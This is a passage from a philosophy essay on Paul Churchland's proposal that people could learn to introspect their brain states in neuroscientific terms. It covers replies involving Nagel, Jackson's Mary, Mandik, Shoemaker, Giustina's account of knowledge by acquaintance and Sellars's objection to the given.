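Researchers could read the robot's self-model only from the outside, but people can report some of their own states directly. They usually use everyday terms such as "pain" or "a sensation of red", while neuroscientists describe the same brains in terms of neurons and chemicals. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), Paul Churchland proposed that people could learn to introspect in neuroscientists' terms. With enough training, someone might notice the dopamine level in part of her brain as directly as she now notices a headache.

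### Hearing the notes in a chord

Churchland starts with perception. A child hears a symphony as one seamless sound. Forty years later, as the conductor, the same person hears distinct chords and can name them. He can do this because he has learned a set of musical concepts and practiced until he can apply them without working anything out, not because his ears are sharper. Similarly, an expert wine taster can detect sugars, acid and tannin in what most people taste only as red wine.

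Scientific concepts can work the same way. The temperature of air is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so someone who can feel that the air is about 21°C could learn to feel that this average is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Her skin responds to the same property under either description.

Churchland argues that introspection depends on learned concepts too. People slowly learn to tell their inner states apart, mostly using distinctions their language already has words for. If a mature neuroscience offered more precise categories, they could practice those instead. The states would feel exactly as they did before, because they would be the same states, but people would describe them differently and notice differences they now miss.

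*The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such* (Mandik, 2006) explains that a person must apply the new concept automatically, without an intermediate inference, so knowing the science would not be enough. Mandik imagines two friends at lunch when a man in a convincing gorilla suit runs past. One friend, who works in special effects, immediately sees a man in a suit. The other believes him but still sees a gorilla. Someone who believed that pains are brain states, but had to reason her way to that description each time, would be like the second friend.

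If Churchland's proposal succeeded, people would know their inner states through different concepts, but they would still be using concepts. "My neurons are firing 90 times a second" is as much a proposition as "I am in pain". So the proposal suggests only that people could do without their everyday categories for inner states. It doesn't depend on Churchland's 1981 argument that beliefs and desires may not exist, since he allows that neuroscience might preserve the everyday categories.

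### Why Churchland needed the proposal

The proposal is part of a defense of materialism, the view that mental states are physical states. Thomas Nagel had argued that experiences are accessible only from the point of view of the person who has them, while anyone can study a brain. Churchland reconstructs one version of the argument like this:

1. I know my sensations by introspection.
2. I don't know my brain states by introspection.
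3. So my sensations are not brain states.

He compares this to an argument about aspirin. John knows that aspirin relieves pain but not that acetylsalicylic acid does, even though they are the same substance. This difference in his knowledge depends on which name he has learned, so it can't show that there are two substances.

Nagel answered in a letter that he meant the stronger claim that nobody could ever know brain states by introspection. This avoids the aspirin problem, because whether something can be known in a certain way is a real fact about it. But Churchland replied that the second premise now assumes what Nagel has to prove. If sensations are brain states, people have been introspecting brain states all along without realizing it, and they could learn to recognize these states under a better description.

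This reply leaves open whether sensations are brain states. Churchland thinks that depends on whether neuroscience can find states with the same causes and effects as sensations, much as physicists did for temperature. He adds that we shouldn't expect to deduce the word "red" from neuroscience, since we can't deduce the word "warm" from the physics of molecules. A theory of heat has to explain how warm things behave, but it doesn't have to predict what words people will use for them.

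### What Mary learns when she sees red

Frank Jackson published the best-known argument of this kind in 1982. In his thought experiment, Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black, white and gray room. She has learned every physical fact about color vision from a black-and-white screen. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

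Churchland replies that "knows" has two meanings here. In her room, Mary has mastered a set of true sentences, but she lacks a representation of red in whatever form her brain uses for color, which presumably isn't sentences. The brain probably has many forms of representation, so she can know the same state in one form and not in another. On this view, Mary gains a new way of knowing a brain state she already knew about, but she learns no new fact.

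He also argues that Jackson's reasoning, if sound, would refute substance dualism as well as materialism. Suppose the mind consisted of a nonphysical substance, ectoplasm, and Mary had learned every truth about it in her room. She still wouldn't know what red is like. A defender of Jackson could answer that only the materialist is committed to a complete account that Mary could learn from a black-and-white screen. Someone who believes in ectoplasm could say that some truths about it can't be taught that way.

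In a related reply, David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains know-how, not a new fact. She gains the ability to recognize red things by sight and to imagine red. This reply works only if know-how differs from knowledge of facts, and it has to explain what know-how is. A guitarist who has lost both hands may still know how to play a song without being able to play it, which suggests that know-how is not simply an ability. Churchland considers the ability account unnecessarily narrow, because any second kind of knowledge would answer Jackson. But he then has to explain why having a representation that isn't a sentence counts as knowledge.

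His other, bolder reply is that Mary might be able to imagine red before seeing it if she had learned to introspect in neuroscientific terms. Churchland suggests testing her by showing her something red without telling her its color. She might identify her sensation as "a spiking frequency of 90 hertz" in a brain network he invents for the example, and add that a tomato would cause it. Similarly, skilled musicians who are given the name of an unusual chord can construct its sound in their heads and then pick it out from several others.

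A sensation of red seems to have no parts, but so does a chord until people learn to hear its notes. According to a theory of color vision that Churchland cites, three values are enough to specify any color people can see, so a sensation of color might be a kind of three-note chord in the brain. In a 1986 paper that Mandik quotes, Churchland gives the example of pink, with firing rates of 95, 80 and 80 hertz. Churchland (2011) called those who still think such apparently simple qualities can't be reduced to anything physical "a worthy minority of our profession".

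The comparison with musicians has a weakness. A musician who imagines an unfamiliar chord has normally heard each of its notes. Mary has seen only shades of gray, in which the three values rise and fall more or less together. To imagine red, she would have to separate values that she has never experienced apart, like someone who has heard only one chord, louder or softer, and has to imagine one of its notes alone. That may be possible, and Churchland claims only that Jackson can't rule it out in advance. He accepts that imagination has limits. If bats have brain machinery that people lack, we may never be able to imagine some of their experiences.

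### Would it really be introspection?

Other philosophers soon responded to the proposal, including Newton (1986) in *Churchland on Direct Introspection of Brain States*. In *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (1985), Sydney Shoemaker accepts that people might learn to report dopamine levels in a "quasi-introspective way". He grants that their awareness of those levels would involve introspection in some sense, but questions whether it would be genuinely introspective.

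An experienced doctor may look at a rash and think "measles" without any conscious reasoning. She sees the rash, but it is less clear that she sees the virus. Similarly, a trained person might introspect a pain in the ordinary way and think "activity in my C-fibers" out of habit. Mandik accepts a similar consequence of Churchland's standard, that someone who automatically thinks of heat when she sees steam rising from a cup of coffee has learned to see the coffee's heat. Anyone who finds that implausible will probably also doubt that making automatic judgments about the brain is enough to introspect it.

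Mandik discusses a more direct conflict with what he calls the Transparency Thesis. When someone looks at a blue square and tries to attend to her experience, she seems to find only the square's color and shape. Defenders of the thesis conclude that introspection reveals only what an experience represents, and nothing about the experience itself, such as which neurons are active.

Mandik sides with Churchland, using the analogy of a thermometer. The height of the mercury normally indicates the temperature around it. If someone replaces the marks for degrees with marks for millimeters, the same column indicates its own height. He sees no reason why people could not likewise learn to respond to a sensation with a judgment about the sensation itself. He thinks transparency seems obvious because children learn to call objects blue long before they think about sensations of blue, if they ever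 do.

This shows that a state can carry information about itself and that a person could learn to use it. But a defender of transparency could accept this and say that the trained person makes accurate judgments about her brain but experiences only the blue square. Mandik's argument also assumes Churchland's view that perception and introspection both consist of attaching judgments to sensations. Mandik thinks some of his opponents already hold a similar view, but someone who rejects it has less reason to accept his conclusion.

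Mark Crooks rejects the comparison between introspection and perception in *Introspecting brain* (2007). He argues that direct introspection of the brain seems plausible because of the idea that people directly perceive the world, which he considers incompatible with the psychology of perception. How much this weakens Churchland's view depends on what "direct" means. Mandik takes Churchland to mean only that a person makes an introspective judgment without inferring it from anything else. A conductor can recognize a chord directly in this sense, however much processing his ears and brain do first.

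The comparison also fails if people don't find out about themselves by looking inward. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Introspection, What?*, lists several theories on which they don't. On one of them, saying "that hurts!" is a complicated way of wincing. If that is right, teaching people to say "my C-fibers are active" would replace one expression of pain with another and reveal nothing new about the brain. Another is the theory, mentioned earlier, that people find out whether they believe it will rain by looking at the sky. This theory threatens the comparison less, because it applies best to beliefs, and Churchland's main examples are sensations.

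### Knowing a thing without knowing a truth about it

Mary's new knowledge of red suggests that some self-knowledge isn't propositional at all, which is a stronger claim than Churchland's. Bertrand Russell drew the relevant distinction in 1910 and developed it in *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912. When you look at a table, you are directly aware of a color. You may then learn that it is crimson and bright, but on Russell's view these truths don't help you know the color itself any better, because you already know it by acquaintance. Acquaintance requires no inference or judgment.

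Most philosophers now use "knowledge by acquaintance" to mean knowledge of truths that comes from direct awareness, such as a person's knowledge that she is in pain when she feels it. In *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance* (2022), Giustina calls this the causal view, because acquaintance produces the knowledge. She defends Russell's position, which she calls the constitutive view. On this view, being directly aware of a conscious experience and attending to it is already knowledge of that experience, whether or not any belief follows.

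Giustina's claim concerns propositions made up of concepts. Some philosophers instead define a proposition as a set of ways the world could be. She concedes that acquaintance might count as propositional on this definition, so part of the dispute is about what "proposition" means. Her main point is that a person can know an experience without having a belief about it.

In Giustina's central example, you try to explain pain to someone who has never felt any. You can tell them that injuries cause it, that it is unpleasant and that it makes people cry out. However much you say, they won't know how pain feels until they feel it. If a description let them imagine pain vividly, she would say that the imagined experience had acquainted them with it. The same would apply to Churchland's Mary if she managed to imagine red in her room.

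To explain what the person is missing, Giustina uses a theory that treats information as ruling out possibilities. If someone draws one of eight numbered balls from a box, learning that the number is odd rules out four possibilities, and learning that it is 3 rules out seven. Information can also come without a sentence. A message that your kitchen window is broken contains only that fact, while a photograph also shows which part is broken and how badly. She thinks beliefs about an experience are like the message, because concepts leave out detail, while acquaintance is like the photograph.

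A defender of the causal view can accept all this and still say that the new knowledge is propositional. When you first feel pain, you can form a concept that is partly made of the experience, and use it to think "pain feels like *this*". Nobody could have that thought without having felt pain, but it is still an ordinary belief. Giustina replies that the experience has to provide the information before the concept can have any content, so someone who feels pain for the first time gains the missing information before they form the belief.

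Giustina supports this with a thought experiment about conscious creatures that can't form beliefs. One of them has felt pain and attended to it, and another never has. The first seems to know something the second doesn't, and what it knows can't be a proposition, because neither creature can entertain one. Giustina also compares these creatures with zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings without conscious experience. Unlike zombies, the creatures have information about how their experiences feel.

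These comparisons probably won't convince someone who doubts that awareness alone is knowledge. The creatures differ in what they have experienced, but they may not differ in what they know. Information alone can't make the difference either, since a photograph contains information but has no knowledge. Giustina therefore requires the information to be available to the creature as a whole for reasoning and action. But if feeling pain once helps the creature recognize or avoid pain later, a critic could say that it has gained an ability, as Lewis and Nemirow said about Mary.

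### Sellars and the need for concepts

Wilfrid Sellars gave the classic objection to this kind of view in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Many philosophers had hoped to base all knowledge on bare awareness of what is present in experience, which they called the given. Sellars argued that no awareness could provide that foundation.

My awareness of a color can justify my belief that it is red only if it gives me a reason to think the belief is true. If the awareness doesn't present the color as anything, it seems to support that belief no more than the belief that the color is green. If it presents the color as red, I must already have the concept "red". I had to learn that concept, and using it well requires other knowledge, such as which lighting makes colors look different from what they are. So the awareness can justify my belief only if it involves concepts and depends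 on other knowledge.

Churchland says his proposal builds on the same work. If people make introspective reports by applying concepts they had to learn, they could learn different concepts.

Giustina quotes the philosopher Brie Gertler, who raises a related objection to Russell. Gertler thinks acquaintance matters for self-knowledge but doubts that it can be knowledge by itself, because knowing an object seems to require thinking about it, and thinking about it requires thinking of it in some way.

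Sellars's argument is about justifying beliefs, so defenders of acquaintance could answer him by making a weaker claim. Giustina says that acquaintance with an experience is knowledge but not belief, so it doesn't need the same kind of justification. She tentatively suggests that attention does for acquaintance something similar to what justification does for belief, because someone who attends more closely to an experience gets more detailed information about it. This avoids the objection, but philosophers who want acquaintance to be the foundation for the rest of our knowledge still have to explain how awareness without concepts could support any belief.

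Giustina also says that readers who reserve the word "knowledge" for beliefs can set the word aside and ask whether acquaintance is an intellectual gain in its own right. To show that it is, she needs a case in which awareness improves a person's grasp of their own state and no belief or ability accounts for the improvement. Her critics need to explain why someone who feels pain for the first time seems to learn something at that moment, before forming any belief about it. They could reasonably answer that the experience only puts the person in a position to learn something. But it is hard to see what evidence could decide between the two descriptions, since the person would go on to think and do the same things under either one.

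### Does the argument depend on consciousness?

Giustina's argument depends on conscious experience. She defines introspective acquaintance as awareness of conscious states, and the information it provides is about how those states feel. A zombie could not have this knowledge, although she allows that it might know how to play a song on the guitar. The robot that modeled its own body could have know-how at most, unless it was conscious.

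Sellars's objection doesn't depend on consciousness, because it applies to any state that is supposed to justify a belief without involving concepts. Churchland's proposal doesn't seem to depend on it either, since it requires only an inner state, a concept that fits the state and a reliable habit of applying the concept to it. Churchland compares introspection to an ammeter, which measures electric current. In an example Mandik quotes, flipping a switch puts a second dial behind the needle, so that the needle shows the strength of the magnetic field inside the ammeter. Churchland says the ammeter is then operating in "introspective mode".
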